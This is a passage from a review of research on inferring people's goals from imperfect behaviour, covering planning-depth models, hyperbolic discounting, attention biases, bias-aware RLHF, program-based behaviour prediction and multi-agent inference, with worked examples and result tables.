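For the pedestrians, most of the gain over the standard method came from simply limiting foresight, while for the drivers the largest gain came from letting foresight vary with the situation. When the models played the crossing game themselves, the new one also waited at the kerb more like a person. It chose to do nothing 4.9 percentage points less often than people did, compared with 15.5 points less often for the standard model. Direct imitation still predicts individual actions better than any model with a reward function.

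The behaviour came from people, so the model could not succeed merely because its own planner had generated the data. But nobody knows these people's true foresight or goals, so the model can only be tested on how well it predicts their behaviour. A flexible router might improve prediction for reasons unrelated to foresight. None of the seven baselines learns a reward function and then mixes several policies of equal depth according to the situation. A baseline that did so would show how much of the gain comes from having four policies to choose from.

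The meaning of "depth" is also less direct than in SIPS. Each policy adds up the reward over its own number of steps, then uses a learned estimate for everything later. Kim and colleagues prove that no discount factor can reproduce a sum that stops after a fixed number of steps, because discounting shrinks distant rewards without removing them. In principle, this separates short foresight from impatience. But the policies still count later rewards through the estimate, and they note that if the estimate were exact, the depth would make no difference on average. Kim and colleagues therefore call the inferred depth a proxy for foresight, and suggest testing it by putting people under time pressure.

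The more realistic planner changed the inferred goals only slightly. The new method's reward functions correlated with the standard method's at about 0.75 on average for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers. Two training runs of the new method on the same people correlated only slightly more strongly, at 0.80 and 0.87. Kim and colleagues do not claim that either reward function is the true one.

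They also compared the inferred depths with questionnaires. Pedestrians whose depth varied more between situations reported less anxiety (correlation −0.30, p = 0.033), but the correlation weakened to −0.23 (p = 0.11) after the researchers controlled for game scores. With a shorter fit of the router, one training run gave a correlation of −0.002. Drivers whose depth increased more near another car reported acting more impulsively (correlation 0.29, p = 0.048), but their rankings on this depth measure differed considerably between repeated training runs. The inferred depths are not yet reliable enough to judge an individual.

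### Choosing where to watch

An observer learns little about how far ahead an agent plans from a situation in which short-range and long-range planners act alike. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* describes a way to find more informative environments before anyone collects data. For each candidate environment, the researchers simulate agents with different limits, infer those limits from the agents' behaviour, and calculate how much the observer's uncertainty falls on average. They then choose the environment where it falls most.

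The environments are branching trees of hidden rewards. Each click reveals one reward, which is −4, −2, 2 or 4, and subtracts 1 from the agent's total. The agent can stop clicking at any time and take the path that looks best. It plans one, two or three clicks ahead and remembers only the last few rewards it has seen. In the first test, the memory is fixed at two rewards and the observer has to infer the planning horizon from five rounds of play. Identifying the horizon with certainty would reduce the observer's uncertainty by ln 3, or about 1.10 nats.

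| Levels in the tree | Expected fall in uncertainty | Correct horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.26 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.39 | 65% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 69% |
| 6 | 0.52 | 72% |

In the smallest tree, agents behave the same way whichever of the three horizons they have, so the observer can only guess. In a second test, the observer also had to infer whether the agent remembered two rewards or five. The five-level tree was the most informative of the four sizes tried in this test, and the observer identified the right combination of horizon and memory 88% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

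The calculation is slow because it repeats the inference for thousands of simulated records, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate how informative each tree would be. In the second test, the network ranked the trees correctly, but it identified the agent's limits in the five-level tree only 46% of the time, about half as often as the exact method. The rule "use the largest tree" ranked the trees just as well, which the researchers attribute to the narrow range of designs. Larger trees also require more work from the participant. For every combination of horizon and memory, trees with three or four levels gave more information per click than the five-level tree.

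These agents, too, were generated from the observer's own model, and the observer knew the rewards, the price of a click and the temperature. The results therefore show only which trees would help an observer infer the agent's limits if people planned in this way. An observer who does not know the goals either could use the smallest tree to infer them, because every planner in the model behaves alike there and a wrong guess about the horizon cannot distort the inferred goal. For example, the observer could first watch the woman in a corridor without locks to learn what she wants, and then watch her at the locked door to learn how far she plans ahead.

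## Simulation tests of models of biases, heuristics and scripts

An observer who does not know an agent's planning budget can try a range of values, because the budget is a single number, but heuristics and biases do not lie on one scale. Psychologists have described many, and knowing one of a person's heuristics or biases rarely helps to predict the others. For example, a man who always joins the shortest queue at the supermarket may choose his pension by copying his brother. Heuristics and biases also depend on the situation. The same man might compare prices on a quiet morning but grab the nearest jar when his child is crying.

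An observer may know that a man follows the rule of joining the shortest queue without knowing what goal the rule serves. The man may be late, have a sore knee or dislike crowds. If he still joins the shortest queue when he has an hour to fill, the rule may serve no goal.

### Giving in to temptation

The most direct approach is to write one particular bias into the model of the agent. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1 / (1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the agent takes $100 today instead. If both payments are 30 days further off, the $110 is worth $3.44 and the $100 is worth $3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, it takes the $100 instead. An agent with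 a constant discount factor never reverses its choice in this way, because each extra day shrinks every reward by the same proportion.

What such an agent does depends on whether it sees the change of mind coming. Evans and colleagues define the value of an action a, judged from d steps away, as

EU_d(a) = U(a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU_{d+1}(a′)]

Here U(a) is the immediate reward, and a′ is the action the agent expects to take next. A naive agent predicts a′ as if it would still weigh rewards the way it does now. A sophisticated agent resets the delay to zero when it predicts a′, so it predicts its own choices correctly. Both choose actions using the Boltzmann model.

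In Evans and colleagues' example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but stops at a donut shop on the way and eats there. The walk looks odd even if she wanted a donut, because another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started. Suppose a donut is worth 4 to her and the café 11, and her hyperbolic discount rate is k = 1. At the start, the closer donut shop is two steps away and worth 4/3 = 1.33, while the café is five steps away and worth 11/6 = 1.83, so she sets out for the café. At the door of the second donut shop, a donut is worth 4 and the café, still two steps away, is worth 11/3 = 3.67, so she goes in.

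Beth has the same tastes but knows that this would happen. A seven-step detour avoids the second donut shop. At the start, the café is worth 11/8 = 1.38 by this route, slightly more than the closer donut shop, so she takes the detour.

An observer can infer Alice's preferences from her route. If the café were worth less than 8 to her, she would have gone to the closer donut shop, and if it were worth more than 12, she would have walked past the second shop. Although she ate a donut, the observer infers that she values the café two to three times as much.

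Modelling hyperbolic discounting can reverse the preference inferred from several episodes of behaviour. Evans and colleagues gave their model three episodes in which the same agent twice ate donuts and once took a detour to the café. The model put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 0.59. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the detour only as noise.

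The observer may also be unsure what the agent knows. Beth's detour leads past a closed noodle shop. She may have been avoiding the donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and settled for the café when she found the shop closed. Evans and colleagues' model infers values, beliefs, discounting and noise together, so it can compare these explanations. Without earlier episodes, it assigns temptation a lower probability than false beliefs or ordinary preferences. Temptation explains Alice's walk only if the café's value falls within a narrow range, such as 8 to 12, and a uniform prior over all values gives that range little probability.

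Human judges reasoned in a broadly similar way, though the evidence is weak. Among 120 people who had already seen the agent go to the café twice, temptation was the most common explanation for both walks. But of the 50 people who saw the three mixed episodes, only 54% (±7 points) thought the agent preferred the café, so they may have been evenly split.

The model also assumes which preference is the real one. It defines preference as value before discounting, so it counts the café as better. The same record would also fit the view that Alice knows best what she wants when the food is in front of her. The model's definition is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and a plausible one for the cake-eater, since it would favour her morning resolution over her afternoon slice.

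### Failing to notice part of the scene

A person who walks up to a locked door may have made a good plan for a corridor without a lock. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse et al., 2025) models agents that first select which objects to think about, then plan as if nothing else were there. Banerjee and colleagues call the selected set a construal. For example, a driver who wants to overtake on a highway has to think about a car in the passing lane, because ignoring it could cause a crash. She can safely ignore a car parked at the roadside, which saves effort.

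The value of a construal C in situation s is

VOR(s, C) = V(s, π_C) − |C|

where V(s, π_C) is the reward that the resulting plan really earns and |C| is the number of objects in the construal. The agent does not simply take the construal with the highest value. It chooses with probability

P(C | s, λ) ∝ exp(VOR(s, C) + Σ λᵢ × nᵢ(C))

where nᵢ(C) is the number of objects of type i in the construal, and λᵢ is the agent's bias towards noticing that type. A driver from North Dakota might have a positive bias for ice, and one from southern California a negative one. The observer looks for the biases that make the recorded actions most likely:

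λ* = argmax over λ of Σ P(actions | C) × P(C | s, λ)

The sum runs over every possible construal, since the observer never sees which one the agent used.

Suppose a driver loses 6 points on average by overlooking a patch of ice near some traffic cones and 40 by overlooking a patch near parked cars, and noticing either patch takes effort worth 1 point. With no bias, she almost always notices both. A bias of −10 reduces the score for noticing the first patch to 6 − 1 − 10 = −5, so she notices it less than 1% of the time. The score for noticing the second patch is still 29, so she notices and avoids it. With a bias of −100, she overlooks both and risks hitting the parked cars. Simulated drivers with these two biases behaved this way in Banerjee and colleagues' grid of roads, where a car on ice slips sideways with probability 0.4.

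A simulation of 1,000 drivers tested whether an observer could recover such biases. Each driver had random biases between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars, and made 125 recorded trips. The estimates for ice and cones were close to the true values, but those for parked cars were much less accurate, because a bias shows in behaviour only when acting on it has minor consequences. Hitting a parked car carries a penalty of 100 and ends the trip, so nearly every driver pays attention to parked cars, whatever her bias.

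Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a driver sees everything, so a driver who crosses ice must either like ice or be careless. Banerjee and colleagues tested how well these explanations fit 100 trips by a driver who tended to overlook ice. They gave the standard model the true rewards and allowed a bonus for driving on ice, more noise and a different discount factor. The best-fitting model drove more erratically than the driver and sometimes failed to reach the destination. It mainly visited the first of two ice patches between the cones, while the driver visited both about equally often. They picked this scene to show that such failures exist, so the result does not show how common they are. A more elaborate bonus might have fitted better.

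They then used a realistic driving simulator with ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. The other cars followed the recorded paths, but the driver under observation was an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers made this agent inattentive by hiding all but one of the other cars from it. Its biases concerned how the other cars were moving relative to its own. The observer reliably recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from 80 trips per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving.

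As in most of the tests in the previous section, the observer's own model generated the behaviour, which weakens these tests. The inattentive drivers also never notice a car halfway through a trip, though a person might. The observer already knew what the drivers wanted, and Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring goals and attention together, which the locked-door case requires, to future work.

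### Learning the bias from data

An observer that assumes the wrong bias can draw absurd conclusions about a person's goals. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks. She has underestimated the work, and she loses sleep over the paper and misses the deadline. An observer that attributes her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting may infer that she enjoys writing late into the night. A machine acting on this inference might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

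Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of specifying a bias. Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. An observer can train it on maps where the agent's rewards and behaviour are both known. The observer can then infer unknown rewards by holding the network fixed and adjusting the reward function until the network's policy matches the agent's behaviour.

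Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that this cannot work without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues added two. The first is that the agent plans in the same way in similar tasks, which stops the network from fitting a different planner to each map. This still allows the flipped pair, with opposite goals and a planner that reverses them, because that planner can also stay the same from map to map. They therefore also assumed either that the observer knows the agent's rewards in some of the tasks, or that the agent is close to optimal. To apply the near-optimality assumption, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the real agent.

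The test used 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. It included six kinds of simulated agent: an optimal one, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted one, one that overestimated how reliably its moves would succeed, and one that underestimated this. Shah and colleagues tested each kind with and without Boltzmann noise. They measured what share of the maximum reward a helper would earn by planning for the inferred reward function. The table averages their results over the six kinds of agent.

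| How the observer models the planner | Agents without noise | Agents with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal agents | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann agents | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts as optimal, then adapts | 87% | 86% |
| Network that learns everything from scratch | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation, assuming near-optimal play | 96% | 48% |

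Learning the planner did better on average than assuming the wrong one. But Shah and colleagues concluded that this benefit was small compared with the reward lost by using a neural network, which only approximates planning. They based this on the optimal agent, for which the exact calculation earned 98% of the reward and the learned planners earned 87 to 89%. The table supports their conclusion for agents without noise. With noise, the exact calculation did about as badly as the network trained on optimal agents, and learning was clearly worthwhile. Real people are noisy, so the approach looks somewhat better than Shah and colleagues suggest. However, it needed 8,000 examples of behaviour with a single bias, and they think people probably have different biases in different tasks.

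The network that learned everything from scratch predicted behaviour best, yet it recovered almost none of the reward. On new maps with the same rewards but different walls, it correctly predicted 72% of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 64% for the network that started as an optimal planner. The exact calculation recovered nearly all the reward but predicted only 26% of the moves. Several moves are often equally good, so an observer can understand an agent's goal and still guess the wrong move. Conversely, a network that learns both the planner and the reward can fit the moves with a "reward" unrelated to what the agent wants.

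More recent models have less to learn. For example, Kim, Jeong and colleagues' 2026 model of pedestrians and drivers uses four fixed planning depths.

### What a known bias reveals

An observer who knows an agent's bias can sometimes learn more about the agent's goals from its mistakes than from perfect behaviour. In a simulation in *Human irrationality*, a driver approaches two other cars. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges between them whether she cares a lot about speed or only a little. If she plans three steps ahead, she still merges when she cares little about speed, but when she cares a lot she tries to overtake by going off the road, so an observer who knows how far ahead she plans can tell from this mistake how much she wants to go fast.

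The measure is again the average fall in the observer's uncertainty. With four possible reward functions, reaching certainty would mean a fall of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Watching the driver reduced uncertainty by 0.70 nats when she planned three steps ahead, 0.56 when she planned five and 0.004 when she planned seven.

The paper's models of bias each change one part of the Bellman equation, which gives the value of a situation to an optimal agent:

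V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′))

Lowering γ, for example, makes the agent short-sighted, and changing P gives it wrong expectations. An optimist multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × value of the outcome), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With ω = 2, it treats an even chance of winning 1 or nothing as an 88% chance of winning. Optimism can also make an agent's behaviour more informative. On slippery ice, a careful agent backs away from a hole whatever lies beyond it, while an optimist heads for the larger of two rewards, which reveals which one is larger.

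In 20 randomly generated environments, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the observer, given enough data, inferred the reward more accurately than from optimal behaviour. This comparison used each bias at its best strength, and many other strengths made inference worse. The researchers also proved that in some environments optimal behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while the behaviour of some irrational planner reveals it completely. That planner is contrived, but the same result holds for Boltzmann agents choosing between two actions. As with the film-watchers, the rate of mistakes shows how much better the better action is.

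These results depend on the observer knowing the agent's bias. When the observer wrongly assumed a Boltzmann agent, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one maze, a short-sighted person goes to a small reward nearby because she cannot see the larger one further off. An observer that assumes a Boltzmann agent concludes that she values the two about equally. The observer's temperature was fixed at 0.1, at which the assumed agent rarely makes mistakes, so a higher temperature would probably have made the observer less confident in its wrong inferences.

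An observer that assumed the right kind of bias often did better than one using the Boltzmann model, even if it got the strength of the bias wrong. It could also do better when it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another, such as heavy discounting for a planning horizon that stops after a few steps. But to learn more from a biased agent than from an optimal one, the observer needs a precise model of the bias. The paper suggests that people could be trained to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, though the study didn't test this.

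### Judging each choice separately

Developers who train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers could also allow for bias one choice at a time. In the method that *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes, a second language model, the judge, estimates the probability D that a choice reflects a cognitive bias. The temperature for that choice is then

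τ = 1 + exp(k × (D − θ))

where θ is the probability at which the choice starts to lose much of its weight and k sets how abruptly this happens. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a temperature of 1.02 and one with D = 0.9 gets 55.6. At the higher temperature, the choice is almost a coin toss in the model, so it has little effect on the inferred reward.

The judge assesses the person's answer as well as the question. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. They then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, although it cannot be more likely than the first. A method that distrusted every answer to this question would also discard the correct ones.

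The researchers tested the method on questions with known correct answers. They labelled the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one, rather than using human raters. On about 2,900 test questions covering 29 biases, a language model trained with the usual fixed parameter gave the correct answer 1.8% of the time. With the adjusted temperatures it did so 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any training on these choices.

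Most of the labels favoured the wrong answer, so the information about which answers were right came from the judge. With the temperatures above, and starting from equal rewards, one correct label has about 18 times as much effect on the reward as three biased labels together. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than with the fixed parameter. For the four biases where its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point. The researchers had also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge, reversing its verdicts where it was usually wrong.

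The judge therefore supplies a normative assumption that cannot be inferred from the choices. This is easy to defend for the Linda problem, which has a right answer. It is harder to defend when someone prefers a blunt reply to a tactful one, because there is no right answer to show whether she is biased or just likes bluntness. The paper acknowledges the risk of paternalism, but says it reinterprets choices only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally.

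### Predicting actions without inferring goals

A driver can expect a pedestrian at a crossing to wait for the green light and then walk, without knowing where the pedestrian is going. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls such a routine a script, a fixed way of acting in a familiar situation without planning afresh. Its method, ROTE, represents each possible script as a short computer program and does not model goals.

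ROTE works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a record of what the agent saw and did. It can first turn the record into a description in plain English.
2. The language model writes many Python programs that might have produced the behaviour. Its instructions are to keep them short and fast, and to assume that the agent moves between a limited number of internal states, such as "patrolling" and "chasing", by fixed rules.
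3. Bayes' rule weights the programs by their prior probability and by how well they match the record. A program gets a probability of 1 − ε for each action it predicted correctly. When it was wrong, the remaining ε is shared equally among the other actions.
4. ROTE runs the most probable programs from the current situation and combines their predictions according to their weights.

With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, a program gives probability 0.9 to the action it predicts and 0.02 to each of the others. If one program matches all of the last 20 actions and another matches 18, those actions are 45² = 2,025 times as likely under the first. Replacing unlikely programs with newly written ones as the record grows helps when ROTE starts with only a few programs.

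Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with three other methods. Behaviour cloning trains a neural network to copy recorded actions. AutoToM has a language model propose goals and beliefs, then applies inverse planning to them. The simplest method prompts a language model directly for the next action.

The first test was in Construction, a grid where agents walk around obstacles and carry coloured blocks. ROTE predicted the agents' actions better than all three rival methods, both one step ahead and over longer stretches. But the agents were ten hand-written programs, with routines such as patrolling the grid or collecting all the green blocks. ROTE never saw these programs, but it was searching for a program, and a program had produced the behaviour. As with SIPS, the result shows that the search works, but not how often real behaviour follows a short program.

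The second test used Partnr, a household simulator in which agents run by language models do chores such as finding a plate and cleaning it. This is a harder test of the idea because nobody had written these agents as scripts. ROTE again did significantly better than its rivals, though the task was only to predict which of 19 high-level tools the agent would use next. All the language models compared had 8 to 16 billion parameters, which is small by 2025 standards, so a stronger model might change the ranking.

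Jha and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Construction, and asked 25 others to watch 20 steps of a person's play and predict the next five. ROTE was about as accurate as these human predictors, and better than the other methods. It did better than people on repetitive routines, such as moving up when possible and otherwise down. People did better on tasks with a clearer purpose, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, and on patrolling clockwise. However, the ten players had been told to act out the same ten routines, so the study shows that ROTE can cope when people follow a script sloppily, but not that people would follow one if left to themselves.

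The amount of structure that suited each kind of agent suggests where scripts stop describing behaviour well. For the hand-written agents, ROTE did just as well when it had to express every script in a strict format of states and transitions. It predicted people better with a looser format, and in Partnr the strict format did significantly worse than open-ended code. Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may suit settings like Partnr better.

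ROTE is slow to make its first prediction because it has to write programs first, but these run quickly, so it is much faster than the other language-model methods over many steps. ROTE can also reuse the programs in a new environment. After 20 steps of observing an agent in one grid, it used the same programs to predict the agent's next ten actions in another. It was less accurate than in the original grid, but still more accurate than the other methods.

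### When prediction is enough

A two-line program could predict everything the cake-eater does, but a helper could not tell from it whether to serve the cake or hide it. Jha and colleagues justify their preference for short programs with Solomonoff's theory of induction, which guarantees that an observer who favours short programs will make few prediction errors in the long run. The guarantee does not extend to inferring goals, because simplicity cannot identify the right reward function, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed.

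Some scripts seem to contain a goal. Several of the agents in Construction search for the shortest route to a block of a certain colour, and a program that reproduces this has to specify the colour. But an agent that heads for green blocks may want them for their own sake, or want to clear a path, or have been told to fetch them. Jha and colleagues note that on some philosophical accounts a belief is just a disposition to act, so a program that captures the dispositions also captures the beliefs. They add that nobody has yet tested whether ROTE's programs match how people think about other minds, and they claim only to predict actions.

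Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* that a model that only predicts behaviour cannot show what an agent would do if its beliefs or wishes changed. In their simulation, pedestrians walk to one of 24 places, such as shops or cafés, according to their preferences and their beliefs about which places are open. A neural network estimates both from a pedestrian's past walks, then uses the estimates and the current path to predict the destination. Users can edit an estimate and see how the prediction changes. Marking a place as closed in the pedestrian's beliefs made the network less likely to predict it as the destination, and replacing the preferences shifted the predictions to places of the newly preferred type.

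The network could learn to separate beliefs from preferences because the simulator supplied the true values of both during training. Shah and colleagues similarly assume that the observer knows the rewards in some tasks. Doering and colleagues do not claim that an observer could recover beliefs and preferences from behaviour alone.

Predicting behaviour is enough when the observer only has to adapt to what the agent will do anyway. A car can rely on a script to avoid a pedestrian, and a care robot can rely on one to have the kettle ready if its owner makes tea at seven every morning. But if the tea runs out, the robot needs to know whether she wants the taste, the caffeine or something warm to hold, and it can't infer this from her routine, which is consistent with all three.

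## Simulation tests with several interacting agents

Most of the simulations so far studied one agent at a time, which avoided the regress that arises when agents reason about each other. For example, a woman at a locked door may be relying on a colleague to bring the key. He will bring it only if he expects her to have left it behind, and she should rely on him only if she thinks he expects that. To predict what she will do, an observer has to model her model of him, which contains his model of her, and so on without end.

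### Cutting off the regress

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extend the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which an agent cannot see the whole situation and acts on the probabilities it assigns to possible situations. In their interactive POMDP, the agent is also uncertain about the other agents. Its model of another agent can include that agent's preferences, beliefs and own models of others.

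To make this computable, they build the models up from the bottom. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about its physical surroundings and treats everyone else as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about which level-0 model fits the other agent, and so on. The possibilities that a level-l agent considers are

IS(l) = S × M(l − 1)

where S is the set of physical situations and M(l − 1) is the set of models of the other agent up to level l − 1. Unlike a level-k player, who responds to one fixed picture of the others, this agent spreads its belief over several models and updates it as it watches.

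The main example is a game in which two agents face the same two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The reward is 10 for finding the prize, −100 for meeting the tiger and −1 for listening for a turn. A growl comes from the correct side 85% of the time. When an agent opens a door, the door creaks and the tiger then moves to a random door. The other agent hears the creak correctly 90% of the time. With one turn left, an agent should open a door only if it is more than 90% sure the prize is behind it, because at 90% the expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as for listening.

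Suppose the first agent listens twice and hears a growl from the left both times, but the second growl comes with a creak from the right-hand door. If the other agent opened that door, the tiger's position was reset at random and the first growl is no longer evidence of where it is. An agent that thinks the other opens each door with probability 0.1 per turn is now 89.6% sure that the tiger is on the left, so it listens again. An agent that models the other as a careful planner concludes that the creak was a false alarm, because the other had heard only one growl, was at most 85% sure, and so would not have opened a door. It is now 97% sure that the tiger is on the left and opens the right-hand door. If the other agent is in fact careless, the first agent is overconfident because its model rules out the mistake that the creak may have indicated.

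The computation nested models require grows quickly with the depth of nesting. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi calculate that an agent who considers at most M models at each of l levels has to solve on the order of M^l planning problems. Suppose each agent considers three models of every other agent, and each of these models contains three models of everyone else. The table gives the number of planning problems, including the agent's own.

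| Depth | Two agents | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| 2 | 13 | 43 | 157 |
| 3 | 40 | 259 | 1,885 |
| 4 | 121 | 1,555 | 22,621 |

With two agents, a depth of 2 requires 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 problems. With five agents, each has four others to model, so every extra level multiplies the number of new problems by 12 instead of 3. The number of combinations an agent must consider also grows: in the tiger game, a level-1 agent has 2 × 3 = 6 with one other agent and 2 × 3⁴ = 162 with four.

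*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reduces this computation by predicting the other agent's actions as if that agent could see the whole situation. Prediction time then grows only in proportion to the depth of reasoning. But an observer who assumed this could not explain why a woman walks to a locked door because she does not know it is locked.

An agent that stops at a finite depth may fail to predict one that reasons further. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi think more computing power could not remove this limit, because an agent without it would have to model the other's model of itself, which leads to the kind of self-reference that makes some problems unsolvable by any computer. Their planning agents have no other shortcomings, since at every level they choose the best action for their beliefs. The framework can also include agents that follow a fixed rule and have no goals, like the random door-opener.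 For an agent that plans with little memory or a slow processor, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi suggest adding these limits to its description, but they leave that to later work.

### Who is cooperating with whom

An observer watching a group can often avoid modelling long chains of beliefs about beliefs by inferring which agents are on the same team. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, built an observer that does this using two kinds of planning. In best-response planning, an agent takes the others' behaviour as given and plans for itself. In joint planning, team members plan as if a single controller were maximising their total reward. The observer can combine the two, for example by modelling an agent that best-responds to two others who are planning jointly. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer the team structure instead of goals, with the Boltzmann model giving the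 probability of each action.

Shum and colleagues tested this observer on a hunting game with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hare stays still and is worth 1 point to the hunter who catches it. A stag runs away, and at least two hunters must enter its square at the same moment to catch it. They share its 20 points. The game ends with the first catch. Thirty-seven people watched nine scenes, a few moves at a time, and rated how likely it was that each pair of hunters was cooperating.

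The observer's answers resembled people's whether all three hunters were working together, only two were, or none were. One move was often enough to reveal a team. Suppose a hunter can step towards a stag or a hare, the temperature is 1, and we ignore the length of the chase. For a team member, the stag is worth 20 and the hare 1. A lone hunter can't catch the stag, so it is worth 0 to her while the hare is still worth 1, and she steps towards the stag only 27% of the time. If both explanations were equally likely at first, a step towards the stag raises the probability of a team to 79%, while a step towards the hare lowers it almost to zero. In one scene, a hunter seemed to be following another towards a stag but then turned back for a hare, which changed both the observer's answers and people's. People were generally less confident than the observer, and in one scene they recognised a team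 sooner, perhaps because they expect cooperation.

The viewers also predicted each hunter's next move. Their predictions correlated with the observer's at more than 0.7, and a level-k model without joint planning did worse. However, hunters in this game have to converge on a stag to catch it, so viewers might simply have looked for hunters moving towards the same place. Shum and colleagues suggest adding doors and obstacles to rule out this shortcut.

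This observer model limits the hunters only through Boltzmann noise and shallow reasoning about the others, since it included structures just one layer deep. Because all the hunters want points, the model can explain a hunter who goes after a hare only as working alone or making a random slip. It would classify her as uncooperative even if she liked hares, had failed to see the stag, or expected her partners to give up.

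### Who is doing what

In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) developed Bayesian Delegation, a method for dividing up work among agents who share a goal but cannot talk. The agents are simulated cooks in a shared kitchen, like the ones in the video game *Overcooked*. Each cook infers who is working on which sub-task, such as chopping the tomato or putting it on a plate. With two cooks and two sub-tasks, there are four possible allocations, because the cooks can split the sub-tasks in two ways or work together on either one.

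Each cook starts by favouring sub-tasks that can be finished quickly. After every move, it uses the Boltzmann model to update the probability of each allocation of sub-tasks, then acts on the most probable one. If the cooks have different sub-tasks, each predicts the other's route by assuming that the other treats everyone else as stationary, then plans around that route. If they share a sub-task, each plans both cooks' moves and carries out its own.

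Wang and colleagues compared this method with four simpler ones, using three recipes in three kitchens. The table shows the average number of steps to finish a dish, with a limit of 100.

| Type of cook | Two of the same type | Three of the same type | Paired with other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 |
| Starts with equal probabilities | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| Never updates its probabilities | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
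| Never shares a sub-task | 71.6 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| Takes its quickest sub-task, ignoring others | 71.1 | 75.9 | 63.4 |

With two cooks, sensible starting probabilities saved 15 steps, while watching the partner saved only about 2. With three cooks, watching the others saved about 7. Watching mattered most when two cooks made a salad that they could assemble in three orders, in a kitchen divided by a counter so that neither could make it alone. Cooks who never updated their starting probabilities often got stuck, each holding something the other needed.

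The mixed pairs are a better test of how the method handles limited partners, because these partners do not reason the way the method assumes. A cook that ignored others took 71.1 steps with a copy of itself but 58.9 with a Bayesian Delegation partner. Averaged over all partners, however, Bayesian Delegation beat the version with equal starting probabilities by only 0.6 steps, within the margin of error.

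In a separate experiment, 45 people watched six scenes and judged what each cook was doing. Their judgements were closer to Bayesian Delegation's inferences than to those of the other four methods. In one scene, a cook takes a tomato to the counter, perhaps to plate it or to free its hands for the lettuce. The next few steps make plating the more likely explanation.

All the cooks want to finish the same dish quickly, so these inferences concern each cook's current task. A cook who avoided the tomatoes because she disliked chopping them would look busy with something else, or just erratic. As in the hunting game, the agents' only limits are Boltzmann noise and shallow reasoning about each other.

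### Teammates with different goals

*Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) presents a method for inferring what each member of a team wants without assuming that the members know each other's goals. The observer starts with a short list of typical reward functions, called profiles. It uses Bayes' rule to work out which profiles each agent would have attributed to its teammate after every move. It then looks for the reward function that best reproduces the agent's behaviour, given those changing beliefs.

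The test was a simulated rescue mission with two agents, a Medic and an Explorer. They searched a grid for victims and had to be in the same place to evacuate one. The Medic could also treat victims, wait, or call for help. Both agents planned two steps ahead and chose actions with Boltzmann noise. The observer saw 16 missions of 25 steps each. The table compares some of the true reward weights with the inferred ones.

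| What the agent values | True weight | Observer knows the teammate's goals | True goals among the profiles | True goals not among the profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic: evacuating | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Medic: waiting | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Explorer: going to a teammate who calls | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Explorer: searching | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Explorer: evacuating | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

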